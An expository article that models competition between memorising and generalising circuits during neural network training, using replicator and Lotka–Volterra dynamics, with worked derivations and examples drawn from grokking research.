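# Modelling competition between circuits during neural network training with replicator dynamics

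## Circuits, training and the replicator equation

The replicator equation, from evolutionary theory, describes how the shares of competing types in a population change when some grow faster than others. Since about 2023, some neural network researchers have described training in similar terms. A network in training often holds several partial solutions to its task at once, and one may eventually produce most of the output. In this picture, the competing types are these partial solutions within a single network.

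### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as two numbers to add, and returns a score, called a logit, for each possible answer. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the answer with the highest logit is the network's answer.

Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on the training examples. For tasks with a fixed list of answers, the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is the average over the examples of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 99% gives a loss of 0.01. The loss never quite reaches zero. Even when the network gets every training example right, training can still lower the loss by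 raising the scores of the right answers, so the weights keep changing.

Gradient descent is the procedure that changes them. For each weight θ it computes the slope of the loss L (how much L would rise if θ rose slightly) and moves the weight a small way in the opposite direction:

θ → θ − η · ∂L/∂θ

The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and a training run repeats the step thousands or millions of times. As the steps get smaller, the path of the weights approaches a smooth curve that obeys a differential equation. This limit, called gradient flow, makes it possible to compare training with population equations.

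Many training runs add weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write it as an extra term in the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so the pull on each weight is proportional to its size. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 1, common values in the experiments below, each step removes a thousandth of every weight, which halves a weight in about 700 steps if nothing else changes it. Under weight decay, a part of the network therefore lasts only while the gradient of the rest of the loss keeps restoring its weights.

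### Circuits, and two ways to add

A circuit is a group of weights in a network that together carry out one identifiable computation. The term is fairly loose. Varma and colleagues use it for any internal mechanism by which a network works, but consider only circuits that run from the input to the answer scores, so that each one is a complete (if possibly bad) solution by itself. Networks aren't built with marked boundaries between circuits, so researchers look for them afterwards, for instance by deleting components and checking what breaks.

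Modular addition is the standard example. The task is to compute a + b mod p, the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 97, for example, the sum of 60 and 50 is 13. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible pairs and 97 possible answers. The experimenter trains the network on some of the pairs and holds out the rest. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, with no digits and nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4.

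A network can fit the training pairs with a memorising circuit, a lookup table that stores the answer to each pair. On any other pair, the circuit is no better than guessing, which is right about 1% of the time.

A network can also fit its training pairs with a rule. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, analysed a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that had learned addition mod 113 from 30% of the pairs. The network turned each number into an angle, combined the two angles with trigonometric identities, and read the answer off the position on a circle. The wrap-around at 113 needs no special treatment because a full turn leads back to the start. The computation used only a few wave frequencies. When the researchers deleted those from the network's output, performance fell to chance, and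 when they deleted the other 95%, it improved slightly. This is a generalising circuit, meaning that it computes the underlying rule and so also works on pairs that were absent from training. Both circuits give the same answers on the training pairs, so training accuracy doesn't show which one the network is using.

The term "memorising circuit" is a slight simplification. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) found that a network training on modular addition scored above chance on unseen pairs well before it had learned the full rule. Its accuracy matched the fraction of unseen pairs that can be solved by swapping a and b and looking up the answer among the memorised training pairs, which is not strictly memorisation.

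### The first report of grokking

Researchers began to speak of competing circuits because of a result from OpenAI. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with about 400,000 weights on tables of operations, including addition, division and the composition of permutations. Their best-known run used division mod 97, with half of the table as training data. Accuracy on the training half was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely changed until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to reach the same level. They used the name "grokking" for this sudden rise in accuracy on unseen data long after the network has fitted the training data.

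More training on the same data fixed the network's poor performance outside its training set, so no new data could have favoured the rule over the table. This contradicts the usual rule of thumb that a network that does well on its training data and badly elsewhere has overfitted, and that more training won't help. The network also had enough capacity to memorise a table. In a further experiment, Power and colleagues assigned wrong answers to as many as 3,000 of the training equations, and the network still reached 100% training accuracy, errors included.

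The delay depends heavily on how much of the table the network trains on. For one of the permutation tasks, with 25–30% of the table in the training set, removing a further 1% of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With plenty of data there is hardly any delay, so *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses only 1,882 of the 9,409 pairs for training on addition mod 97. In Power and colleagues' tests on permutations, weight decay more than halved the data needed, compared with most other changes to the training procedure. However, the million-step run used no weight decay, so an explanation based on weight decay alone is incomplete.

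Power and colleagues guessed that noise in training might push the network towards flatter and simpler solutions, and did not write about competing circuits. A year later, Merrill and colleagues described a competition between two subnetworks. They trained networks with 1,000 neurons on a different task, the product of three hidden bits out of forty. Before the jump in accuracy, the output depended on a large part of the network. Afterwards, six or eight neurons were enough to reproduce it, and these neurons had grown rapidly while the rest shrank. Calling this a competition fits what they saw, but does not on its own explain why the small group won, or why it won when it did.

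### The replicator equation

The replicator equation is the simplest way to make such talk exact. Taylor and Jonker introduced it in 1978, and Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, give the standard mathematical survey. In its general form it reads

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of type i, with all shares adding up to 1, and dxᵢ/dt is the rate at which that share changes. The fitness fᵢ is the growth rate of type i per unit already present, so the amount of a type with fitness 0.02 grows by 2% per unit of time. The average fitness of the population, weighted by share, is f̄ = x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + … . A type gains share when its fitness is above this average and loses share when it is below. Harper and Safyan (2020), in *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics*, call the difference fᵢ − f̄ "excess fitness".

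When the replicator equation is applied to a network, the types are circuits. The strength w of a circuit is how much it contributes to the output, its share is its strength as a fraction of the total, and its fitness is the growth rate per unit of strength that training gives it at that moment. The equation requires each circuit to grow in proportion to its current strength, but it does not require circuits to reproduce. The plain formula for gradient descent lacks this factor of current strength, which appears only under certain conditions on how the weights combine. Because of this factor, a share of exactly zero stays at zero, so the equation can describe how existing circuits compete but not how new ones form.

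A more convenient form follows in two steps. Divide both sides by xᵢ, and the left-hand side becomes the rate of change of log xᵢ, which therefore equals fᵢ − f̄. Write the same for a second type j and subtract. The average cancels:

d/dt log(xᵢ/xⱼ) = fᵢ − fⱼ

Sigmund (2011), in *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory*, gives an equivalent formula as the quotient rule. To track how two types compete, one needs only their two fitnesses, no matter how many other types there are, although the other types may affect those fitnesses.

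Suppose there are two types with constant fitness. The first starts with a share of 1%, and its fitness is higher by 1 per unit of time, where the unit might be a thousand training steps. The ratio of the shares starts at 1/99, and its logarithm at −4.6. The logarithm then rises along a straight line, by 1 per unit. The share itself follows x(t) = 1/(1 + 99e⁻ᵗ):

| Time | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4.6 | 6 | 8 | 9.2 |
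|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the first type | 1% | 7% | 36% | 50% | 80% | 97% | 99% |

The share follows an S-curve. It stays near zero for the first two units of time, climbs steeply through the middle and flattens out just below 100%. At the halfway point it is rising about 25 times as fast as at the start, although the fitness advantage has not changed. A small, steady advantage can therefore produce what looks like a sudden event, which makes the model an attractive explanation for grokking. The shape is weak evidence by itself, because many other processes also produce S-curves.

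Lowering the starting share a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, only doubles the time to the halfway point, from 4.6 to 9.2. Halving the fitness advantage has the same effect.

Fitness need not be constant, and then the outcome may change too. If each fitness depends linearly on the shares, Sigmund shows that the equation for two types becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[a − (a + b)x]

where x is the share of the first type, a is the advantage of the first type when it is very rare, and b is the advantage of the second type when that one is very rare. If a is positive and b negative, the first type takes over from any starting share above zero, and with the signs reversed the second does. If both are negative, being common is an advantage and the starting shares decide: with a = −1 and b = −3, the first type wins if it starts above 25% and disappears if it starts below. If both are positive, neither wins.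 With a = 1 and b = 3 the first type settles at 25% and stays there. With three or more types there may be no final state at all, since the shares can circle endlessly as in rock-paper-scissors. So a forecast of the winner has to begin with how fitness depends on the shares, and a measurement of who is ahead early on settles the matter only in some cases.

### The Lotka–Volterra equations

Ecologists usually count animals and not shares, and they use a different set of equations:

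dyᵢ/dt = yᵢ (rᵢ + cᵢ₁y₁ + cᵢ₂y₂ + …)

Here yᵢ is the population size of species i, rᵢ is its growth rate when all species are rare, and cᵢⱼ is the effect of each unit of species j on the growth rate of species i, which is negative if j competes with i. For circuits, the natural counterpart of yᵢ is the strength of circuit i. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) started from these equations to model networks that learn modular addition.

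Hofbauer proved in 1981 that a replicator equation for n types, with fitness linear in the shares (fᵢ = aᵢ₁x₁ + … + aᵢₙxₙ), is equivalent to a Lotka–Volterra system for n − 1 species. The proof measures every type relative to the last one, using the ratios yᵢ = xᵢ/xₙ. By the log-ratio rule, yᵢ grows at the rate fᵢ − fₙ, which is the sum of the terms (aᵢⱼ − aₙⱼ)xⱼ. Replacing each xⱼ by yⱼxₙ and taking out the common factor xₙ gives the Lotka–Volterra form with rᵢ = aᵢₙ − aₙₙ and cᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ − aₙⱼ. Because xₙ is positive, it affects how fast the system moves along its path but not the path itself. Conversely, a Lotka–Volterra system reduces to a replicator equation for the shares if all its species have the same basic growth rate r. With unequal rates, its behaviour is in general richer.

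The equivalence preserves which circuit wins but not how long it takes to win, which matters when predicting the step at which a network will start to generalise. Shares also omit the circuits' total size. If weight decay shrinks every circuit by half, the shares stay the same, but the answer scores are smaller and the loss is higher.

### Predicting the winner

The shares of any positive quantities that change smoothly over time obey the replicator equation exactly if the fitness of each is defined as its growth rate per unit. Under this definition, a circuit that overtook another must have had the higher average fitness along the way, so finding that it did adds no information. The equation becomes informative when the fitnesses are derived from something other than the outcome, such as the initial weights, the training data or the first few training steps.

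So far researchers have managed this in part. Nanda and colleagues found quantities that change smoothly before the jump in accuracy, but could not predict when the jump would come. Ding and colleagues found that a network's components are more likely to survive the stronger they start and the more they grow in the first few steps. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats grokking as a race between two timescales and measures one of them separately, as the time a network needs to memorise random answers. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), circuits ranging from concentrated to nearly fully distributed carry out the same periodic computation for modular addition, and the experiments examine how the learning rule selects among them. That suggests fitness depends on the training procedure as well as the circuit. The question for all of these models is whether one can predict which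 circuit will win from quantities measured before it has won.

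## When gradient descent behaves like a population model

In the replicator equation, a circuit's rate of change has its current strength as a factor. The same factor appears in gradient descent when a circuit's strength is a product of several weights, as it normally is in a network with more than one layer, because the signal passes through one weight after another.

### Growth in proportion to strength

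The smallest example is a circuit with two weights, u at its input and v at its output, and strength w = uv. Suppose the loss L depends on u and v only through w. Raising u by a small amount raises w by v times that amount, so the slope of L along u is v · ∂L/∂w. Gradient flow then gives

du/dt = −v · ∂L/∂w

dv/dt = −u · ∂L/∂w

By the product rule, dw/dt = v · du/dt + u · dv/dt, and therefore

dw/dt = −(u² + v²) · ∂L/∂w

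If the two weights are equal, u² and v² both equal w, which leaves

dw/dt = −2w · ∂L/∂w

Each weight scales the gradient that reaches the other, so a weak circuit learns slowly. The circuit's fitness is −2 · ∂L/∂w. Two weights that start equal stay equal, because u² − v² is constant under the equations for du/dt and dv/dt.

None of this depends on the choice of loss, but squared error makes the fitness easy to write out. Let gᵢ(x) be the output of circuit i on input x when its strength is 1, so that the network's output is the sum of the terms wⱼgⱼ(x). Let the residual error r be the target y(x) minus the network's output. If L is half the average of r² over the training examples, then −∂L/∂wᵢ is the average of gᵢ · r, so a circuit grows when its output is aligned with the remaining error.

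Weight decay adds a penalty of (λ/2)(u² + v²), which shrinks each weight at the rate λ and their product at the rate 2λ. Writing out r in full gives

dwᵢ/dt = 2wᵢ (sᵢ − λ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼwⱼ)

This is a Lotka–Volterra system. The average of gᵢ · y, sᵢ, measures how well circuit i matches the target. The average of gᵢ · gⱼ, Cᵢⱼ, measures how much circuits i and j overlap. It is large if they give similar outputs on the training examples and zero if their outputs are unrelated. Circuits compete to the extent that they correct the same errors. If Cᵢⱼ is negative, they help each other, since each leaves errors that the other can correct. Berthier (2022), in *Incremental Learning in Diagonal Linear Networks*, derived the same system without weight decay and identified it as Lotka–Volterra.

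Let W be the total strength and xᵢ = wᵢ/W be circuit i's share of it. Then log xᵢ grows at the rate fᵢ minus the growth rate of W, which is the share-weighted average fitness f̄. So dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄), which is the replicator equation. The fitnesses depend on W as well as on the shares, so a full prediction must also track W. With cross-entropy loss, the shares obey the same equation, but r becomes the gap between the correct probabilities and the network's, and fitness is no longer linear in the strengths.

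Weight decay lowers every circuit's fitness by the same amount, 2λ, so it doesn't directly change the difference in fitness between any two circuits. It can still determine which circuit wins through its effect on the residual error. Suppose circuits A and B both give correct answers on the training data, but A produces two units of correct output per unit of strength and B produces one. Let ρ be the fraction of the target still missing. Then A has fitness 2(2ρ − λ) and B has fitness 2(ρ − λ).

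Suppose B starts far ahead, with a strength of 0.1 compared with 0.0001 for A. Without weight decay, training stops when ρ reaches zero, and at that point B supplies 98% of the output. A was fitter throughout, but the error reached zero before A could catch up. With λ = 0.1, B on its own can only reduce ρ to 0.1, where its growth and decay balance. A still has a fitness of 0.2 there, so it keeps growing and eventually reduces ρ to 0.05. At that level B's fitness is −0.1, and B dies out. Competition continues in this case because weight decay prevents the error from reaching zero.

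### Linear networks, where the equations are exact

Real circuits rarely satisfy these assumptions exactly, but some simple networks do. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied networks with no nonlinear operations between the layers. Extra layers do not let such a network compute anything new, but they change how it learns. Saxe and colleagues split the relation between inputs and outputs into independent patterns, or modes, each with some strength s in the data. For uncorrelated inputs, one hidden layer and suitably aligned starting weights, the strength w of a mode in the network obeys

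dw/dt = 2w(s − w)

with time in units of one over the learning rate. This is the equation above with no weight decay and no overlap between modes. Each mode rises along an S-curve, and the time it takes is roughly proportional to 1/s. For example, take two modes with s = 1 and s = 0.5 that both start at one millionth. The stronger one is halfway up after 6.9 units of time, when the weaker one has only reached 0.001. The weaker one is halfway up at 13.1. On a graph this looks like two separate stages of learning, although both modes were growing from the start.

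In simulations with 32 input patterns, these curves reasonably approximated linear networks with small random starting weights and networks with a nonlinear hidden layer. Saxe and colleagues cautioned that the agreement for nonlinear networks probably depends on the task.

Each mode in this solution ends at its own value of s, whatever the others do. The modes therefore do not really compete, and none drives out another, even though the replicator equation holds for their shares. They do compete when the hidden layer has fewer units than the data have modes. With ten hidden units, the only stable end state contains the ten strongest modes.

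In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) analysed an even simpler type of network, the diagonal linear network, in which each input feature has its own hidden unit and pair of weights. Each feature is then a small circuit of exactly the kind derived above. Strengths of this form can't change sign, so a feature needs one unit for positive effects and another for negative ones. They studied problems with more features than examples, where many solutions fit the training data perfectly, and asked which one gradient flow reaches.

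Which solution training approaches depends on the size of the starting weights. From very small weights, training approaches the solution with the smallest sum of absolute strengths, which tends to use few features. From large weights, it approaches the one with the smallest sum of squares, which spreads the strength over many. Because features grow in proportion to their current strength, the best-matched ones can start tiny and multiply many times over before the rest become noticeable. When only a few features matter, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of features if the starting weights are very small, and in proportion to the number of features if they are large.

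Berthier followed the whole training path of such a network. In the limit where the starting strengths go to zero, features switch on one after another, and between these activations the network stays at the best solution available with the features already active. The proof covers only features with zero or negative overlap, so it describes species that help each other. It doesn't cover a memorising and a generalising circuit for the same task, because these overlap positively. Under its own technical assumptions, *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (2023) proves a similar result for models with diagonal weights, in which each stage adds at most one new component.

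A feature can switch on late and still be important. In one of Berthier's simulations, which had four features, the last to switch on had the second-largest strength in the final solution, and its arrival reduced the loss more than any other. This can't happen if features do not overlap at all, because they then switch on in order of how much each reduces the loss.

### Depth changes the growth law

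Suppose now that the strength is a product of D equal weights, one per layer, so w = uᴰ. The slope of L along each weight is uᴰ⁻¹ · ∂L/∂w, and the same steps as before give

dw/dt = −D · w^(2−2/D) · ∂L/∂w

Saxe and colleagues found this law for deep linear networks. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) proved a version for products of whole matrices and a much wider range of losses. In that version, the strengths are the product's singular values (the sizes of its independent components). The exponent is 0 for one layer, 1 for two, 4/3 for three and 3/2 for four, and it approaches 2 as layers are added.

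For example, circuit A starts at strength 0.000008 and circuit B at 0.000001, but B matches the residual error 50% better. The table gives their strengths when the stronger circuit reaches 1. Both circuits correct the same error, so their growth slows by the same factor as the error shrinks, and this doesn't affect the comparison.

| Layers | Growth proportional to | Strength of A | Strength of B |
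|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a constant | 0.67 | 1 |
| 2 | w | 0.08 | 1 |
| 3 | w^(4/3) | 1 | 0.00005 |

With one layer, a circuit's current strength doesn't affect its growth, and the circuits end up in proportion to their matches. With two layers, the better match wins if it has enough time, and smaller starting strengths give it more time. With three, A's early lead decides the outcome, and shrinking both starting strengths by the same factor would not help B. B levels off at 0.000064 however strong A becomes. Arora and colleagues derived the general pattern, in which the lagging component grows in proportion to the leader with one layer, as a power of the leader with two, and towards a ceiling with three or more.

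They also tested how depth affects the recovery of missing entries in a 100 × 100 matrix built from five or ten independent components. Products of three or four matrices recovered the missing entries much more accurately than products of two when few entries were known, but all depths did well when many were known.

Deeper circuits also take longer to escape small starting weights. According to *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026), the escape time from starting weights of size s grows like −log s in the ordinary diagonal network and like 1/s with three layers. Cutting the starting weights from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore doubles the escape time in the ordinary network and multiplies it by a hundred in the three-layer one.

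Weight decay puts weak circuits at a further disadvantage. A circuit of strength w across D layers grows at a rate of D(m · w^(1−2/D) − λ) per unit of strength, where m is −∂L/∂w before decay and λ is the decay coefficient. With two layers, the factor of w disappears, and a circuit grows from any starting strength as long as m exceeds λ. With three layers, m = 1 and λ = 0.1, any circuit with a strength below 0.001 shrinks. A better circuit that appears late may therefore never take over.

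Chemists and biologists who study the origin of life arrived at the same three-way division. Szathmáry and Maynard Smith modelled early self-copying molecules with the equation dx/dt = kx^q, as *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain* recounts. Kamimura and Kaneko (2017), in *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network*, work through what happens when such molecules compete in a reactor that holds the total constant:

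- If q is below 1, a rare type has a very high growth rate per unit and always comes back, so everyone survives.
- If q equals 1, the type with the largest k wins from any starting share, which is survival of the fittest.
- If q is above 1, a rare type has almost no growth per unit and can't displace a common one even if its k is larger. This is survival of the first.

In chemistry, for example, growth is slow when a strand of genetic material sticks to its own copies, which blocks further copying. *Adaptive Dynamics of Parabolic Replicators* (Meszéna and Szathmáry, 2001) calls the result "survival of everybody". Under plain gradient descent, no number of layers gives an exponent between 0 and 1, so only the one-layer network belongs in this group. Only a two-layer network gives Darwinian selection in the usual sense.

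Many networks contain paths of different lengths, so circuits with different growth laws can compete. Sakref and Rivoire (2023) found in *On the exclusion of exponential autocatalysts by sub-exponential autocatalysts* that sub-exponentially growing molecules can drive out exponentially growing ones, but the reverse is impossible in principle. The same reasoning applies when a one-layer circuit competes with a two-layer circuit. The one-layer circuit regrows from zero whenever there is error it can correct, but the two-layer circuit dies out if the one-layer circuit keeps the error too small to offset weight decay.

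### The same result as geometry

The choice of metric, the rule for measuring distance, explains the factor of w more compactly. Gradient descent moves in the direction that reduces the loss most for a given distance, so its path depends on the metric. Under the ordinary Euclidean metric, moving a share from 1% to 2% is as far as moving it from 50% to 51%. The Shahshahani metric, also known as the Fisher information metric, divides each squared change by the share itself, so the squared distance from 1% to 2% is about fifty times that from 50% to 51%. Gradient descent under this metric therefore changes the shares of rare types slowly.

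Harper and Safyan explain that the replicator equation is gradient ascent on mean fitness under this metric when fitness is linear in the shares and the effect of type i on type j equals the effect of j on i. With the Euclidean metric, the same fitnesses give a different rule, in which dxᵢ/dt equals fᵢ minus the unweighted average of all the fitnesses. This rule does not multiply a type's growth by its share, so a type with a share of zero can reappear.

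Training a network uses the Euclidean metric on the weights. For a balanced pair u = v with strength w, small changes satisfy du² + dv² = dw²/(2w). Euclidean distance between weights is therefore Shahshahani-type distance between strengths, so the training procedure doesn't have to be changed to use that metric. For D layers, the denominator becomes D · w^(2−2/D), which is the factor in the growth law.

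The symmetry condition also holds, because the average of gᵢ · gⱼ equals the average of gⱼ · gᵢ. This rules out endless rock-paper-scissors cycles, since gradient flow on fixed training data always either lowers the loss or stops.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law*, extends this comparison to most learning algorithms. The law is

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

where Δθ is the change in the parameters. The force f is the slope of performance, the metric M is a matrix that rescales the force in each direction, the bias b covers momentum and other pushes that don't come from the current slope, and ξ is noise. In natural selection, M is the covariance matrix of the traits, so a population evolves quickly along directions in which its members vary. In plain gradient descent M is constant, and in Newton's method it is the inverse of the curvature. Frank derives the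 law from the Price equation, an accounting identity for changes in a population average, and then lets the population shrink to a single point.

The law is correct by construction, as Frank acknowledges. It is a way of dividing up change, not an empirical hypothesis, so it can't show that training selects among circuits. But it does give a precise test of whether two processes are alike, which is whether they have the same M. For balanced two-weight circuits that share no weights, M is diagonal, with entries 2wᵢ, which is the replicator equation's matrix up to scale.

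### Equating training with natural selection itself

A separate argument derives stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, from a model of evolving organisms. In the model, a parent whose genome is a list of continuous numbers produces an exact copy and a slightly mutated copy. One of the two becomes the next parent, and the fitter one is more likely to be chosen. Mutations are equally likely in every direction, but those that increase fitness survive more often than those that reduce it. The components perpendicular to the fitness gradient cancel on average, so the expected step points along the gradient.

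The argument needs a fixed fitness function, a genome of fixed length, very small mutations and no mixing of genes between lineages. Mutations must also be rare enough that each one spreads to the whole population or disappears before the next arrives. The argument also holds for a larger population with many mutations at once if genes mix freely throughout it. Real populations meet none of these conditions exactly.

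Even under these conditions, it is too strong to call the two processes "equivalent". The noise in stochastic gradient descent comes from the choice of examples, so two weights whose gradients are proportional on every example move together even when their average gradient is zero, whereas random mutations would move them independently. The length of the evolutionary step also depends on the slope in a way that the argument does not determine. And almost any blind local search will follow the gradient on average, because the gradient is the only direction that the problem singles out.

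A defender of the analogy can reply that varying environments would also produce correlated noise in evolution, and that common training methods already alter the step length in many ways. These points support a general resemblance between gradient descent and a population model, but not conclusions that depend on the details. The details matter in practice because different optimisers can reach solutions with different properties.

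The equivalence between gradient descent and a population model has a more basic limitation when applied to competition between circuits. It treats the whole network as one organism in a single lineage, so the circuits correspond to parts of one genome, not to rival organisms. Its fitness function is also fixed, but competition between circuits arises because each circuit's fitness falls as others correct the errors it could have corrected. These objections don't apply to the product-of-weights derivation, which doesn't rely on the equivalence.

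### Where the derivation breaks

The assumption u = v is the easiest to drop. If u² − v² = δ, the factor u² + v² equals √(δ² + 4w²). When the strength's magnitude is well above δ/2, growth is proportional to strength, as before. When it is well below δ/2, growth is close to constant, as in a one-layer network. For example, a circuit with u = 0.1 and v = 0.001 has a strength of 0.0001 but grows 50 times as fast as a balanced circuit of the same strength.

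An unbalanced circuit can also grow from zero strength, as one with u = 0.1 and v = 0 does. *Pruning as Evolution* (2026), which assumes replicator dynamics for groups of weights without deriving them, lists as an advantage that extinction is effectively irreversible without mutation, but this does not hold for such a circuit. Weight decay shrinks the imbalance δ at the rate 2λ. Very small starting weights also help, because δ is then small compared with the strengths that matter later.

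Very wide networks fail to behave like a population model for a related reason. Suppose a circuit consists of k parallel pairs of weights with random starting values. Its strength is the sum of the products uv, whose positive and negative terms mostly cancel. Its growth factor is the sum of all the squared weights, so it is much larger. For 10,000 pairs, the growth factor is typically about 200 times the strength, compared with twice the strength for a balanced pair. The weights then hardly move as the network fits the data, so the growth factor stays roughly constant and the circuit grows additively, which researchers call the kernel regime. Woodworth and colleagues found that large starting weights also lead to this regime, and that standard starting values put the deep nonlinear networks in their experiments at its edge. Whether selection by share takes place may therefore depend on the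 scale of the starting weights, which few people choose with this in mind.

The derivation also assumes that each circuit has its own weights, since a weight that serves two circuits ties their growth rates together.

The choice of optimiser may matter most for language models. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, is harmless for small steps. Harper and Safyan show that a momentum setting of β speeds up the replicator equation by a factor of 1/(1 − β), or ten at the common value of 0.9, without changing its path. Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, also divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. In Frank's terms, this replaces the constant metric with one built from the history of the run.

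In the extreme case where the division is perfect, every weight moves at the same speed c, and a balanced two-weight circuit obeys dw/dt = 2c√w. The exponent is one half, the same as for the molecules that stick to their copies. With D layers it is 1 − 1/D, which is below 1 at every depth. The quality of the match also stops affecting growth, because only the sign of the gradient is left, so a circuit that barely helps grows as fast as one that helps a lot. Real Adam is less extreme. It averages over noisy batches, and a weight whose gradient keeps changing sign makes little progress, so circuits that help consistently still have an advantage. But the growth need not be exponential, so one would have to measure the growth law for a transformer trained with Adam before applying the replicator equation to its circuits.

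## Memorising and generalising circuits in grokking

Varma and colleagues attribute the delay in grokking to two circuits. The memorising circuit forms quickly, while the generalising circuit forms more slowly but produces the same logits with smaller weights. Once both exist, weight decay shifts strength to the generalising circuit, and accuracy on unseen examples rises.

Efficiency here means how much correct output a circuit produces for a given weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Even after training accuracy reaches 100%, the gradient keeps increasing the weights while weight decay shrinks them. The more efficient circuit should therefore be the stronger one when these two effects balance.

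Whether the rule is the more efficient solution depends on the amount of training data. If the experimenter adds one more pair to an addition table, a memorising circuit has to store another answer, which takes extra weight. A generalising circuit already gives the right answer and need not change. With fewer than five training pairs, storing the answers probably takes less weight than computing the rule, but with thousands it may not. The two circuits should be equally efficient at some critical dataset size in between, and grokking should occur only above that size.

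### A simulation with two lookup tables

To check that these ingredients are enough to produce grokking, Varma and colleagues built a simulation without a real network. Each circuit is a fixed table of answers multiplied by an adjustable strength. Both tables are right on every training example. On unseen examples, the generalising table is still right, but the memorising table gives a wrong answer with equal confidence. Each strength is the product of two numbers adjusted by gradient descent. One number starts at zero in both circuits. The other starts at 1 for the memorising circuit and 0.005 for the generalising circuit, which makes the generalising circuit strengthen slowly at first. At equal strength, the memorising circuit has twice the norm of the generalising circuit.

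In this setting the generalising circuit hardly grew before step 2,500. It then replaced the memorising circuit, and the total norm fell. When Varma and colleagues instead gave the generalising circuit twice the norm of the memorising one, the generalising circuit never grew. When they started both circuits from the same initial values, the loss on unseen examples fell along with the training loss, so there was no delay. So grokking in the simulation needs both the head start and the difference in efficiency. The simulation tests the logic of the explanation, but it can't show that real networks contain two such circuits.

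### Two circuits and one residual error

The Lotka–Volterra system derived above for two-weight circuits gives a version of this account that is simple enough to solve by hand. Let the target be 1, and let circuit i with strength wᵢ add aᵢwᵢ to the output. The residual error r is then 1 − a_G·w_G − a_M·w_M, where G is the generalising and M the memorising circuit, and each strength follows

dwᵢ/dt = 2wᵢ (aᵢr − λ)

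The squared weights of a balanced circuit add up to 2wᵢ, so aᵢ measures its efficiency.

As in the earlier example with circuits A and B, each circuit on its own would bring r down to the threshold where its growth and decay balance, here λ/aᵢ. Only the circuit with the lower threshold survives. Ecologists apply the same rule to species competing for a single nutrient, where the species that can persist on the least of it displaces the rest. Changing λ doesn't change which threshold is lower, because both are proportional to it.

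As an illustration, with numbers that do not come from any network, let a_G = 1, a_M = 0.5 and λ = 0.01, with starting strengths of 10⁻⁸ for G and 10⁻² for M. M reaches half its full strength after about 5 units of time and then levels off, with r at 0.02. G grows twice as fast as M in this period, but it starts so low that it only reaches about 0.0004. At r = 0.02 the two terms in M's growth rate cancel, while G still grows by 2% per unit of time. G supplies half of the output at about time 427, when r has fallen to 0.013. Eventually r settles at 0.01, where M shrinks by 1% per unit of time.

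The timing follows from a short calculation. The growth rate of log w_G is 2(r − λ), and that of log w_M is 2(0.5r − λ). Subtracting twice the second from the first removes r and leaves 2λ, so

w_G/w_M² = 10⁻⁴ · e^(2λt)

Weight decay is thus the only thing that changes this ratio. The table gives the results for three values of λ.

| Weight decay λ | M at half strength | r after memorisation | Growth rate of G at that r | G supplies half the output |
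|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 0 | 0 | never |
| 0.01 | 5.4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 427 |
| 0.02 | 5.5 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 214 |

Doubling λ leaves twice as much error for G to grow on and halves the time to the takeover, but has almost no effect on memorisation. With λ = 0, M removes all the error and both circuits stop growing, with G supplying only 0.04% of the output even though it is twice as efficient. With cross-entropy loss, the error shrinks without ever reaching zero, so G keeps growing. But G would catch up only when each circuit's logit reached 2,500, and no training run would last long enough for that because the error falls exponentially as the logits grow.

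G's share of the output rises from 10% to 90% between about time 288 and time 617, which is not very sudden. Accuracy can change much faster. If M gives confident wrong answers on unseen examples, as in Varma and colleagues' simulation, those answers all become correct as soon as G's logit overtakes M's.

For general efficiencies, G grows at the rate 2λ(a_G/a_M − 1) once M has levelled off. If the efficiency ratio a_G/a_M falls from 2 to 1.1, G takes about ten times as long to take over, and at a ratio of 1 it never does. This may partly explain why grokking slows so steeply with less training data, which Varma and colleagues list as unexplained.

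### Taking data away from a network that has learned the rule

Varma and colleagues tested their account on one-layer transformers that learned addition mod 113, which has 12,769 possible pairs. To measure the efficiency of memorisation alone, they trained networks on random answers, which leave no rule to learn. For the generalising circuit, they used networks trained on large datasets and checked that the trigonometric rule accounted for over 95% of the size of the logits. As the dataset grew, memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce the same logits, while generalising networks did not, as predicted. Results varied widely between runs, however, and some memorising networks were more efficient than the generalising ones.

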